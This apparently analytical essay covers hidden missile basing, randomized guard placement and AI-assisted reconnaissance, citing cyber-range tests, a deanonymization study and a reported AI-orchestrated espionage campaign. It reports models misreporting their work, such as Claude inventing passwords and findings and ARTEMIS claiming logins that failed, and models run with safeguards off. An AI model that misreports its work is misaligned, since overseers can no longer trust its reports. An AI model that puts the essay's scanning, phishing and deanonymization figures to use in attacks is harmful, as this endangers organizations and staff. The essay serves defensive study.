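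Partial knowledge would also help an attacker. A sensor that ruled out half of the empty shelters would reduce the minimum attack from 4,600 warheads to 2,400. But separate clusters limit the damage from a single leak. An attacker who located one missile would save 22 warheads in that cluster and learn nothing about the other 199 missiles, as long as each missile's shelter was drawn independently.

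To keep the missiles' locations secret, the Air Force planned to fill every empty shelter with a simulator, a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete that imitated the mass and other detectable features of a missile and its launcher. Whenever a transporter visited one shelter in a cluster, it would stop at all 23. At each stop it might collect a missile, deliver one, or swap one simulator for another, and an observer was not supposed to be able to tell which.

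The Air Force expected to move each missile only about once every six months. A spy who located a missile on a random day would therefore have about three months, on average, before it moved. A Soviet missile needed roughly half an hour to arrive, so the plan relied on preventing observations rather than making them stale. The moves limited how long any successful observation would stay useful.

The *Acronyms and Glossary* also lists a faster alternative, "dash on warning," in which vehicles would rush the missiles to nearby shelters when an attack seemed to be under way. The missiles' locations would then have changed before the attacking warheads arrived. Carter's system had only a limited ability to dash this way.

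The plan kept the missiles' locations secret but made their number public, because arms treaties limited that number and the Soviet Union needed a way to check it. The shelters would have had openings through which satellites could confirm that a cluster held no more than one missile. A large mound of earth across the entrance to each cluster would have taken at least a day to move, making it hard to bring in a second missile unseen.

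Critics objected that the United States could never know whether the missiles' locations were still secret. One Los Alamos scientist thought the secret was safe for the 1980s but worried about the technology of 20 or 25 years later. Supporters replied that Soviet leaders would face the same doubt, since they would be risking their country on the belief that they had found every missile. The Air Force also planned to have its own experts try to locate the missiles, with more information than it expected any spy to have. Such a test is useful for any hidden placement because it can reveal a weakness, but an attacker with better methods may still succeed where the experts fail.

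The plan could also fail without a leak if the attacker built more warheads. Medalia reports the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate that, without a treaty, the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads for use against the shelters by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. To keep 100 missiles safe, the United States would then have needed 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters by 1990, and 550 in 12,500 by 1995. At the 85% success rate, 7,000 warheads would destroy 72% of the 8,250 shelters, leaving 28% of the 360 missiles, or about 100. The United States would have had to predict the size of the Soviet force several years in advance because shelters take a long time to build.

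The Reagan administration considered a smaller system of 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. It would have cost $28.7 billion instead of $40.7 billion, but 2,000 Soviet warheads could have struck every shelter twice and left only two or three missiles.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) found five ways to base the missile that seemed feasible, but each had serious risks, high costs or other important drawbacks. In October 1981 the Reagan administration canceled work on the shelters, according to *MX Missile, Shelter, Launch Methods Undergo Testing*.

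### Hiding which missiles the interceptors will protect

A defender who can shoot down some incoming warheads gains by hiding which targets she will protect. Suppose she has 100 silos and 50 interceptors. She assigns each interceptor to one silo, where it stops the first warhead to arrive. The attacker has 100 warheads, and every warhead that gets through destroys the silo it targets.

If the attacker knows which silos have interceptors, he sends one warhead to each of the 50 unprotected silos and the remaining 50 warheads in pairs to 25 of the protected ones. The defender has 25 silos left. If the interceptors' locations are secret, she keeps 50 silos on average, twice as many. The attacker can then send one warhead to every silo, which destroys the 50 unprotected ones, or two warheads to each of 50 silos, which destroys those 50.

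The advantage is much larger if the defender protects a few real missiles among many empty shelters. In the 1980s the US Army planned a short-range system called LoAD to defend the MX missile. GAO's *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile* (1980) describes one defense unit for each missile, with a radar, a data processor and nuclear-armed interceptors. The unit would be hidden among the shelters in the same way as the missile.

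Suppose an attacker aims one warhead at each of the 23 shelters in a cluster that hides one missile. The defender can ignore the warheads heading for empty shelters and fire only at the one that threatens the missile. If her unit survives long enough to stop one warhead, the attacker has to aim two at every shelter, since he doesn't know which one she will protect. He then needs 46 warheads, which is 23 more than he would need without the defense. If he knew where the missile was, the defense would only raise the number he needs from one to two.

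The minimum attack on all 200 missiles would rise from 4,600 to 9,200 warheads without any new shelters. GAO thought LoAD, if the Army could make it work, would be an economical way to protect the MX against a Soviet force larger than SALT II allowed.

Firing the interceptor may give away the missile's location. An attacker who could watch the first wave arrive might see which shelter the defender had protected and aim a second wave at it. Planners called this tactic "shoot-look-shoot." It would work only if the second wave arrived before the defender could move or launch the missile.

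### Mobile missiles and the time it takes to hit them

A missile on a truck doesn't need 23 shelters if the truck can drive away before a warhead arrives. Suppose the truck travels at 40 kilometers an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys the missile anywhere within 5 kilometers. Fifteen minutes after a sighting, the truck could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 kilometers. That circle has four times the area one warhead covers, so the attacker needs at least four warheads to cover it. After half an hour the attacker needs at least 16, and after two hours at least 256.

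The number of warheads needed grows with the square of the delay, so an attacker who halves the delay needs only a quarter as many. The missile's advantage shrinks if it has to stay on roads. On a single straight road, it could be anywhere along a 40-kilometer stretch after half an hour, and four warheads would be enough to cover that stretch.

All this assumes the missile is already moving. Art Hobson compares ways to base nuclear missiles and finds mobile ones stable if their owner scatters them at random over large areas, but not if they wait together at known garrisons. A garrisoned force with 500 warheads could be vulnerable to a surprise attack by as few as one to three submarines. Mobility protects garrisoned missiles only if their owner gets enough warning to move them.

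Moving defenses also creates evidence of where they are. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a nuclear missile on the road needs a mobile guard force with its own vehicles. Most countries also keep warhead crews apart from launch crews as a safety measure, so all of these groups have to communicate. An opponent can monitor their messages and follow their vehicles with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or mobile phones. A defender who moves her missiles more often gives the opponent more chances to track them.

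During the Cold War, slow photo processing protected mobile weapons by giving them plenty of time to move. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*, photographs of Soviet missiles in the Cuban missile crisis took many hours or even days to develop.

### Whether better sensors end concealment

Scholars disagree about how well mobile missiles and submarines can still hide. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons can destroy hardened silos and better remote sensing can find hidden launchers, which has undercut both of the traditional ways to protect a nuclear arsenal. Paul Bracken similarly argues that large-scale data analysis and computer vision, combined with drones and precise weapons, are making the hunt for mobile missiles faster, cheaper and better.

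Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that concealment was never as good as most analysts believed. In their account, the United States learned to track both submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, with important successes that scholars have underrated. Submarines can hide in vast stretches of ocean, but an opponent who follows one from port doesn't have to search for it. This history gives some support to the view that sensors will keep improving faster than hiding places. It also shows that an arsenal can deter attack even when its owner overestimates how well she has hidden it, because her opponent may not trust his intelligence enough to act on it.

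In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues instead that AI may favor the hider, because it can help the hider deceive an opponent's sensors as well as help the opponent interpret the data those sensors collect. A research proposal that the Stanton Foundation posted as an example for applicants describes a similar divide. One camp holds that the competition inherently favors the attacker because missiles are becoming more accurate and sensors more sensitive. The other holds that sensible investments can keep even small arsenals safe.

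Part of this disagreement is about which delay the new technology shortens. AI can cut the time between taking a picture and recognizing a launcher in it, but not the missile's flight time. Suppose the latest sighting is an hour old when the attacker fires, and his missile takes half an hour to arrive. In the earlier example, he would need at least 144 warheads to cover every place the launcher could have reached. If he knew where the launcher was at the moment he fired, he would still need at least 16, because the launcher keeps moving while his missile is in the air.

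The attacker could avoid this by correcting the missile's aim in flight, firing from much closer, or keeping an armed drone above the launcher. A drone can follow the moving launcher, so the attacker doesn't have to guess where it has gone. Continuous tracking followed by a quick strike is therefore much more dangerous to the defender than frequent photographs, but it is also much harder to keep up over a large country that can shoot down drones.

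The two camps may also disagree about how many launchers an attacker can tolerate missing. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average two or three survive, and if the outcomes are independent, he destroys all 50 only about 8% of the time. With a 99% chance for each launcher, he destroys them all about 60% of the time. An attacker who fears retaliation by even one surviving missile may be deterred by odds that would satisfy an attacker with less to lose from a miss.

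Assuming that the attacker finds each launcher independently favors the defender. If the attacker broke the code that all 50 crews used, or learned to recognize the one type of truck that carried the launchers, he might find every launcher at once. Using different vehicles, routes and means of communication would make this less likely. So would good decoys, unless his sensors could recognize nearly all of them.

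None of this evidence settles the dispute. The historical successes that Long and Green describe show that an attacker with enough resources can find some hidden weapons, but he would need to find nearly all of them in the same short period. The argument for deception depends on the hider knowing what the other side's sensors can detect. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the hunt for them as evolving together, so an advantage on either side may not last.

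Faster tracking also gives both sides less time to correct mistakes. The Strategy Bridge article warns that tracking is now tightly coupled to missile movements, which raises the risk of accidental war. An opponent following a country's launchers minute by minute may think the country is preparing to fire when it is only moving them to make an old sighting useless.

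## What AI reconnaissance can reveal about networks and institutions

Finding a mobile missile takes satellites or drones, but anyone with an internet connection can survey a company's network or read what its staff have posted. With AI, both take much less effort. How much this reconnaissance hurts the defender depends on whether the attacker learns her stock, her placement odds or her current placement. In a network, her stock is the security tools and staff she has, and her current placement is which machines they protect today.

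A scan reveals part of the current placement, and it reveals more about the targets than about the guards. A machine that offers a service has to respond to connections, so a scanner can find it. The scanner misses a sensor that only listens to passing traffic, because the sensor doesn't respond.

### Mapping a network

Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that network scans were already automatic, so AI may not make them much faster. But AI can decide where to look next and interpret the results.

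In *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026) simulated reconnaissance on networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines. A language model directed a standard scanner for ten minutes in each run, with 20 runs per set-up. When it picked one machine at a time on the largest network, it found less than 6% of the open ports, the numbered entry points where programs accept connections. Each step took more than ten seconds, so it had time for only about 50 steps. When it planned scans of many machines at once, it found 92% to 100%.

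The 92% came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model run locally. Only 3 of its 38 suggestions were useful on a 30-node test network, but with batches the results depended mostly on the scanner. The 100% is less certain, because Örsdemir and colleagues assumed the stronger model's speed and error rates instead of measuring them. In all 20 of that model's batch runs on the 100-machine network, a decoy held up the scan for five minutes, but the model still found every open port in time.

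The attacker also wants to know which service runs on each open port. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes BLMProbe, a system in which one AI agent searches the web for information about a service and another checks the resulting label. It identified services with 95.86% accuracy. At that rate, it would mislabel about 54 services on a network with 1,295 open ports, like the largest one in the simulation, which is probably accurate enough for an attacker who needs only one way in.

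### Finding the weak points

A map of the network doesn't show which entry points are badly protected. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI finds such weaknesses on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each searched it for up to ten hours, as did two versions of ARTEMIS, a system in which one AI model supervises others that work in parallel. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from several companies.

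| Searcher | Findings | Valid findings | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | $18 | $30 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | $60 | $87 |

The last column assumes ten hours of work at the hourly rate and leaves out the time of the researchers who watched ARTEMIS throughout. The mixed version came second among all participants on a score that combined the severity and technical difficulty of the findings, while the GPT-5 version scored 53, below the professionals' average of 61.

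ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person would easily avoid. It reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because exploiting the flaw required a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers could not open it.

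The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so a real intruder would have had a harder time. However, the models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of this improvement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in which Anthropic's model attacked a simulated company network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps, which ran from reconnaissance to complete control. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

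AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test from later that year. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no account on the company's systems. AISI gave them the goal of taking control of the research division's Windows machines and no further help.

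*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These figures cover the whole break-in, so the reconnaissance alone took less time and money.

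Since AISI hadn't planted a route, the models must have found weak points that the network's designers didn't intend. An attacker with such a model may know a defender's weak points better than the defender does.

The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team responded to alerts, and the machines lacked the latest updates. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network was small and tidy. A real company's messier network would take longer to search, but it would probably contain more forgotten weak points.

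### AI in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the organization's entire network and identified the most valuable systems, such as databases.

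In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes each, one person could do 48 reviews in an eight-hour day. The real number was probably lower because operators had to check the results carefully. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as important discoveries.

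A false finding does an attacker little harm if he can test it unnoticed, but he may lose the whole operation if the test sets off an alarm.

A year later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency found that AI tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures immediately and were cheap to run on a large scale. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* deals with attackers who use AI agents to break into networks.

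The agency also found that the attackers weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness. But attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Many organizations have in effect relied on nobody looking for such weaknesses.

This seems to conflict with AISI's results, because the models in Zero Energy devised new techniques. The results probably differ because the criminals and spies were combining attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, whereas AISI tested two of OpenAI's strongest models without safeguards. Attackers also have little reason to invent techniques while the old ones still work. The agency's finding describes what attackers were doing in late 2026, and they may be able to do more with better models.

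In all these cases, people chose the targets or set the goal. In the espionage campaign they also approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. The Zero Energy test is the best evidence here about an AI acting on its own, because the models worked for hours without help. It shows that they could find their way through a network, but not that they would choose to attack one. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise concerns human attackers, and predicts that AI will make them faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

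### Staff, purchases and rosters

An institution's staff may also reveal information about it when they complain about shifts or describe equipment on anonymous accounts. An attacker can use these posts once he knows who wrote them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind anonymous online accounts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They gave an agent with web search a description of each user based on that user's posts. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25. In nearly all the others it gave no name. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while an investigator might need hours.

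These users had never tried to hide, so they were easier to identify than most. In two smaller tests with Reddit users, the agents identified 25% to 52% of the users. Of the names they gave, 72% to 90% were right. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists, the agent seems to have named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it refused or gave up on the other 22. Lermen and colleagues had to judge those matches by hand, so they can't be sure of the exact numbers.

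Lermen and colleagues also built a method for searching large numbers of profiles. It extracts revealing details from a person's posts, finds similar profiles, and then has a language model compare the best candidates. With 99% of its answers correct, the method matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An older method matched 0.1%, and the new one matched only 4.4% without the final comparison. According to the researchers, the models relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and mainly made those clues easier to find.

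The few accounts that matter are still hard to find. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 accounts, of which ten belong to guards at his target. If the AI correctly names 67% of those guards and mistakes 1% of the other users for guards, he gets about seven right names and ten wrong ones. The search costs $1,000 to $4,000, or roughly $150 to $600 per right name, and he doesn't yet know which names are right.

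Staff profiles and public records mostly reveal the stock. An attacker can learn from a purchase notice how many baggage scanners an agency will have, and he may learn from a job advertisement which software it uses. He can also estimate the number of guards on duty. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If he counts 13 guards in directories and online profiles, he can guess that about three are on duty at any time. If he finds only nine of the 13, he will guess two, and in the ten-target example he would then expect to succeed 80% of the time instead of 70%.

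The attacker can't learn today's placement from these records if the defender drew it after they were written, but he can learn it from a stolen roster. In the espionage campaign, Claude searched stolen data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. One such task took Claude two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. If an organization keeps tomorrow's guard positions in a database, an intruder using AI may no longer need to know where to look for them.

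An attacker can also trick staff into revealing information. Lohn notes that this deception can go only as fast as people respond, so AI may not speed it up much. AI's main advantage may be that it can tailor messages, which lets the attacker contact fewer people. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of answering a generic message, a 10% chance of answering a tailored one, and a 5% chance of reporting either kind. To have a 40% chance of at least one answer, the attacker must send about 25 generic messages, which carries a 72% chance that someone reports him. With tailored messages he needs only five, and the chance of a report falls to 23%.

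Lin and colleagues excluded deceiving staff from their test, but a mail server on the university's network let anyone send properly signed email without logging in, which would have made such deception easier. Searching a network for technical flaws can therefore also help an attacker who plans to deceive people.

### Why the odds take longer to learn

Scanning more often doesn't help an attacker learn the placement odds much sooner. If a defender moves her sensors at random once a day, a program that scans a thousand times a day still records only one placement per day. Suppose a machine has a sensor on 30% of days. After watching for 100 days, an attacker's estimate of that figure will typically be off by about five percentage points, however often he scans. He can learn faster only if he knows that many machines have the same odds and combines his observations of them.

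AI can help the attacker more in studying past deployments. Old photographs, videos and online posts may show where checkpoints stood on hundreds of earlier days, and software can go through this material quickly. AI also makes it cheaper to keep watching, so an attacker who weighs the cost of each extra day of surveillance, as in the 2013 model by An, Brown and colleagues, can watch for longer.

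None of the experiments described here measured how well AI estimates placement odds. Such estimates could do little harm to a defender in a zero-sum game who already uses the best odds, but much more to one who follows habits or asks a language model to choose her placements.

### Placements that leave no digital trace

AI can search only what someone has recorded or what a sensor can see. If a supervisor rolls dice each morning and tells the guards in person where to go, no intruder can find the assignments in a file. If the supervisor also enters them in an online calendar or sends them to the guards' phones, each copy gives an attacker another place to find them.

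Keeping the random draw of guard posts offline protects it only until the guards take up their positions. After that, a person or a hacked camera near a post can show whether it is guarded. An attacker with neither learns nothing more from a better AI model.

Physical barriers also limit what an attacker can do with the information. If he finds a water pump's controls through the internet, he may be able to operate the pump from abroad. If the pump has only a hand valve behind a locked door, he has to send a person, who can be in only one place at a time and may be caught. Many defenders will find it too slow or expensive to run everything this way, but most can keep just the day's placement offline and leave the rest of the schedule on a computer.

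### Scans that expose the attacker

Attackers who search a network also reveal something about themselves. According to Martin, the National Cyber Security Centre finds that current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect. It warns that this may change if their developers start to care more about stealth.

Lohn observes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. An attacker who can test only one machine a minute without attracting attention needs five and a half days to test 8,000 machines once each. If the defender moves her sensors every day, his map is out of date before he finishes it. He can go faster by spreading the scan over many computers, but then she has more chances to notice that they are working together.

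Lohn also models how detection protects a network with several layers of defense. Each attempt to get through a layer succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt exposes the attacker with probability d. Once he has broken a layer, it stays broken for him until the defender discovers him. Lohn gives his chance of getting through all n layers undetected as

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p),

where n(1 − p)/p is the average number of failed attempts. With 15 layers and both probabilities at 5%, the formula gives less than a 5% chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through.

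That is too optimistic, because the formula treats every attacker as having average luck. At each layer, an attacker with these odds is about as likely to get through as to be caught. Passing 15 layers is about as likely as tossing 15 heads in a row, so with 100,000 attackers, a few will probably manage it. When luck is allowed for, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 99%.

More layers still help a lot, as Lohn argues. With 22 layers instead of 15, the chance falls below 5% even allowing for luck. With a thousand times as many attackers, the defender would need 33 layers. With the original 100,000 attackers but half the chance that each failed attempt exposes them, she would need 38. AI that halves the chance of exposure is therefore a greater threat to her than AI that multiplies the number of attackers by a thousand.

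AI may help the defender detect more hostile scans. Lohn suggests that defenders can use more sensitive alarms if AI can investigate the alerts. Suppose a network records 10,000 suspicious events a day, of which ten are hostile scans. A less sensitive alarm catches five of the scans and raises ten false alerts, few enough for a small team to check. A more sensitive alarm catches nine but raises 200 false alerts, which is too many for the team but not for an AI system that can sort them reliably.

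NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that the defender can't use AI in the same way attackers do, though she can still do much with it. One likely reason is that her mistakes can do more harm. An attacker's agent that misjudges a machine wastes a few minutes, but the same mistake by a defender's agent may cut off a hospital ward. Martin reports that the agency's David Chismon thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

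The company that runs the AI model may also notice an attack, as Anthropic did in 2025. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims as it went. But a company can see only how people use the models it runs, so it can't detect an attacker who runs an open model on their own computers.

### Finding her own weak points first

The defender can use the same tools to search her own network. Futurescot describes the National Cyber Security Centre's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks. These agents are only planned, but AI is already helping software makers find flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers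 of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

Cheap searching could favor the defender, because she can start first and doesn't have to hide. In the test by Lin and colleagues, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but none found more than 13. Suppose a network has 49 flaws and each AI search finds nine of them at random, the number that the better version of ARTEMIS found. Ten searches would have an 87% chance of finding any given flaw. After 30 searches, the chance that at least one flaw remained undiscovered would be about one in ten. At $590 per ten-hour search, those 30 searches would cost her about $18,000, plus the cost of fixing the flaws.

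Real flaws aren't equally easy to find. Most of the professionals found the same two, while only one or two people found most of the others. Lin and colleagues also tested the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on four flaws that it had missed, including the one in the mail server. It found each at least once, but only after they told it where to look or what to look for. If the defender ran 30 searches with the same system, all 30 might miss the same flaw, and an attacker with a different system might find it on his first try. The defender would do better to use several AI systems and some human testers.

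## How much of the gain from randomization survives

An AI attacker who surveys a site or network well may learn where some of the guards are today. The ten-target example shows how quickly this reduces the benefit of placing guards at random. The figures are illustrations based on assumed inputs, except those attributed to a named study.

### What one look is worth

The defender places three guards uniformly at random among ten equal targets, and a guard always stops an attack. Before choosing, the attacker inspects j targets and sees correctly whether each has a guard. If he finds an open one, he attacks it and succeeds. If all j have guards, he attacks a target he hasn't inspected. He therefore fails only if j + 1 particular targets all have guards. With k guards and n targets, his chance of success is

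1 − C(k, j + 1)/C(n, j + 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one look, for example, he fails only if the target he inspects and the one he attacks instead both have guards. Ten targets form 45 pairs, and the guards cover three of them, so he fails 3/45 of the time.

The attacker succeeds 70% of the time with no look, 93.3% with one, 99.2% with two, and always with three. When the attacker gets no look, hiding a random placement gains the defender 30 percentage points. One accurate look removes 23.3 of those points, or 78% of the gain.

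The attacker sees an open target on his first look 70% of the time. Otherwise he sees a guard, which leaves only two guards for the other nine targets, so a blind attack on one of those succeeds 78% of the time. If he keeps looking until he is sure of an open target, he needs about 1.4 looks on average. In a Lotto contest, an outnumbered attacker soon sees more than he can match, but here he needs only one open target.

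The defender can't improve on these figures by choosing other odds, because the targets are all alike and favoring some of them would only help the attacker. She can easily do worse, for instance by using the ring scheme.

Learning the placement odds still gains him nothing here, however many past placements an AI system reconstructs.

On a network, an attacker who knows the odds must still work out the best route. Lin and colleagues prove that this is easy if he sees where the sensors are, but NP-hard if he knows only the odds. This difficulty is unlikely to protect a small network, because their approximate method found the best route in 992 of 1,000 test cases.

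### Denser coverage

The table gives the attacker's chance of success against different numbers of guards.

| Guards for ten targets | No look | One look | Two looks | Three looks | Share of the gain lost to the first look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 50% | 78% | 92% | 98% | 56% |
| 7 | 30% | 53% | 71% | 83% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 11% |

The first look removes a share (n − k)/(n − 1) of the gain, so the proportional loss is largest when coverage is low. The loss in percentage points is largest with five guards.

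If there are very many targets and a fraction f of them have guards, an attacker who gets j looks fails with probability about f^(j + 1). To succeed at least 99% of the time, he needs three looks if 30% of the targets have guards, 43 if 90% do, and 458 if 99% do.

A person can walk past three checkpoints but would struggle to inspect 458 machines. Where coverage is thin, a human attacker can already find an opening, and AI only makes the search easier. AI makes a bigger difference when the defender has relied on an attacker needing many inspections. Even dense coverage won't stop a scanner that inspects thousands of machines, unless something makes each inspection slow, risky or unreliable.

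### Redraws

Suppose the attacker gets one accurate look, but with probability r the defender redraws the placement before he strikes. After a redraw his observation is worthless, and he succeeds 70% of the time. Otherwise he succeeds 93.3% of the time, so his overall chance is

0.7 + 0.233·(1 − r).

This is 82% if she redraws before half of his strikes and 72% if she redraws before nine in ten.

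The value of r depends on how soon he strikes after looking, as well as on her schedule. If she redraws once every 24 hours at an hour he can't predict, a look 12 hours before the strike gives him an 82% chance of success, and a look one hour before gives him 92%. He should therefore look as late as he can. *Assets Defending Differential Games with Partial Information and Selected Observations* (2021) studies an attacker who pays for each observation of a moving defender, and likewise finds that he may need to look more often near the end.

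Kouam and Rass give a formula for attacks that take several steps. If the attacker makes λ moves per hour on average and the defender returns at random times, μ times per hour on average, he completes n moves before she returns with probability

(λ/(λ + μ))^n.

An attacker who makes two moves for each of the defender's visits has only a 13% chance of finishing a five-move attack in time. If AI made him ten times faster, that chance would rise to 78%. In the ten-target example, if the defender redraws the guards at each visit and the attacker takes his one look at the start, the same speedup would raise his chance of success from 73% to 88%.

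The defender can respond by redrawing her allocation more often or by slowing the attacker down. Lohn notes that defenders can require human approval for risky actions, limit the speed of transfers, or lock accounts after failed attempts. Such delays give her more time to move the guards before he can use what he saw, though they don't stop him from looking.

### Detection

Suppose the defender notices a look with probability d and stops the attack whenever she notices one. One look then gives the attacker a success rate of 93.3% × (1 − d). At d = 25% this equals the 70% he would get by attacking without looking, so above that level he does better not to look.

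In general, looking once stops being worthwhile when d exceeds k/(n + k − 1). With nine guards for ten targets, this threshold is as high as 50% because a blind attack is so likely to fail that the attacker will accept more risk to avoid it.

Detecting reconnaissance works especially well when most targets are guarded, because the attacker needs many looks to find an open one. Suppose there are very many targets and he keeps looking until he finds an open one or gets caught. If 99% of targets are guarded, he succeeds about 50% of the time when each look carries a 1% chance of detection, and 16% of the time when it carries a 5% chance. If only 30% are guarded, he still succeeds 93% of the time at a 5% chance of detection, since he usually needs only one look.

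These figures assume that detection ends the attack. If the defender's only response to noticing a look is to redraw the guard allocation, the attacker still has his 70% chance, so looking never hurts him. If he can start again under another identity, detection may only delay him.

### Misreadings

An attacker may also misjudge what he sees. Suppose his one reading is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the target has a guard. He correctly recognizes an open target and succeeds 56% of the time. In another 24% of cases he correctly sees a guard and goes elsewhere, where he succeeds seven times in nine. In 14% he mistakes an open target for a guarded one and goes elsewhere, where he succeeds six times in nine. In the remaining 6% he attacks a guard and fails. His total is

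0.56 + 0.24·(7/9) + 0.14·(6/9) = 84%.

The defender can cause such errors by hiding guards or by putting dummies at unguarded targets. In this example, hiding a fifth of the guards lowers the attacker's success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and so does putting dummies at a fifth of the unguarded targets. If the attacker can't see any of the guards, reconnaissance doesn't help him. A network sensor that only listens is nearly invisible to him, as long as he can't steal a file that gives its location.

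An attacker can correct random errors by looking again, but this doesn't help him against a dummy that fools him every time. The defender should therefore worry when the signs that identify a dummy become public, since an AI agent can learn them from a paragraph of text.

Moderate versions of these measures work well together. Suppose the defender redraws her allocation before half of all strikes and catches 10% of looks, and the attacker misreads 20% of targets. With only one of these measures in place, the attacker succeeds 82% to 84% of the time after one look. With all three, he succeeds 69% of the time, slightly less than if he attacked without looking.

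### Published models of surveillance

The adversarial leakage model of Xu and colleagues is the closest published counterpart to the one-look calculation. For the ten targets, it gives the attacker a success rate of 0.7 + 0.233·(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the chance that his look fails. A failed look therefore has the same effect as a redraw. The model also allows for targets of unequal value, but not for several looks.

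*Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) reviews models in which an attacker scans several machines, one after another or all at once, and succeeds if he finds at least one vulnerable machine. In the ten-target example, an attacker under that rule would succeed 70% of the time after one look and 93.3% after two. He needs one more look than the example's original attacker to reach the same chance of success, because the original attacker strikes an uninspected target if every look shows a guard. The review also finds that most games about deception assume precise observations, which makes them overestimate how well an attacker does when he misreads what he sees.

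Xie and colleagues let an AI attacker divide a fixed budget among real machines and decoys, but their defender doesn't respond. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) uses language models to help the defender decide where to put decoys. Neither paper models an AI attacker who buys looks at the defenses and a defender who sets her placement probabilities in response.

### Which numbers the evidence can supply

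The price of a look is the easiest quantity to estimate. In the ten-target example, a first look raises the attacker's chance of success by 23 percentage points, so if a successful attack is worth $10,000 to him, he should pay up to about $2,300 for that look. AI agents can already probe a machine for a few dollars or less, so on most networks price alone won't stop him from looking.

The accuracy of an attacker's reconnaissance is harder to predict. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI makes high-quality technical intelligence cheaper but will greatly increase disinformation and fabrication. An attacker may therefore get many more readings but have less reason to trust each one.

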